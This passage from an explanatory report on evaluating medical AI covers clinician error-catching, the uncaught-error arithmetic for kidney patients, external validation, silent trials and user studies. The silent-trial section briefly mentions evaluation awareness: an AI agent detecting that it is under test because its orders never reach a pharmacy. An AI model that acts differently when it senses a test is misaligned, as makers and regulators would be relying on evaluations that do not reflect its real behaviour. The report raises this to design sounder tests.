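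The participants were also not ill, and people with more medical knowledge may do much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial with 68 students. Students with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one.

### Whether clinicians catch a stronger model's errors

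Many devices rely on a clinician to catch the model's mistakes. If a stronger model's mistakes are more convincing, clinicians may catch fewer of them. No trial seems to have measured how many errors clinicians catch when they use models of different strengths.

The existing evidence suggests that clinicians often fail to use correct AI advice, rather than relying on AI too much. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model only slightly improved doctors' diagnoses. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors who had its help, so the doctors must often have rejected or overlooked correct answers. But an average can conceal both problems, because a doctor may ignore good advice on one case and accept bad advice on the next.

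Clinicians may rely too heavily on more accurate models. In the radiology study described earlier, these models were no less confident when they were wrong. Clinicians who rarely see an error may also check less carefully. But small models' errors can be convincing too. Nananukul and Kejriwal give an example in which a smaller and a larger Qwen model explain their answers to the same question equally fluently, but one explanation contains a single wrong anatomical fact.

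In the running example, suppose clinicians catch 60% of the smaller model's errors. That model fails in 3.94% of cases overall, so 1.58% of cases end in an uncaught error. The larger model fails in 2.26% of cases, so it remains safer overall unless clinicians catch less than about 30% of its errors. For kidney patients, if clinicians catch 60% of the smaller model's errors and 30% of the larger model's, the rate of uncaught errors rises from 0.4% with the smaller model to 10.5% with the larger one. That is a 26-fold increase, compared with a 15-fold increase in the model's own failures.

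A maker could measure this before release by randomly assigning clinicians to review answers from the old or the new version, under realistic time pressure, with some of each version's own errors included. The errors should be ones the models actually made, because invented ones may be easier to spot. The maker should also count how often clinicians reject correct answers, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting every answer.

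### External validation, silent trials and prospective studies

External validation, the most basic check on whether results carry over, tests a model on data from a source not used in its development, such as another hospital. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images. They could confirm independent external validation in only 173 (24.5%). Only 10 studies reported on calibration or uncertainty, for example whether predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

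These were research studies, and a company might do more validation before applying for clearance. Missing validation doesn't mean that a model would fail elsewhere. But a maker who adapts one of these models often has no published evidence that it works beyond its original data. External validation on stored images also leaves out the people who will use the device.

A silent trial, which is a shadow deployment before release, is one of the forms of clinical confirmation FDA suggests. It largely avoids contamination because current patients' cases are newer than the model's training data. It also greatly reduces the risk from evaluation awareness because the inputs are real, though an AI agent might still detect the test if, for example, its orders never reach the pharmacy.

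Silent trials can also collect enough cases quickly. At the rate in the monitoring example, the 58 kidney cases needed for a paired comparison would arrive in about six days. If hospital records identify those patients, clinicians would need to grade only 116 answers, one from each version for each case. Silent trials still could not detect very rare failures.

A silent trial doesn't show how people will use the answers, and it can't test a full conversation. To test both, the maker needs a study in which people use the device. Such a study can reveal missed symptoms, ignored advice and uncaught errors, but it is a poor way to find a failure confined to a small group, since 1,000 patients would include only about three of the kidney failures.

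Prospective results can also go out of date before they are published. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released stronger models. A maker can't repeat a long trial for every update, but it could repeat a silent trial and a smaller study with users. The user study needn't be expensive if participants work through written scenarios. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298.
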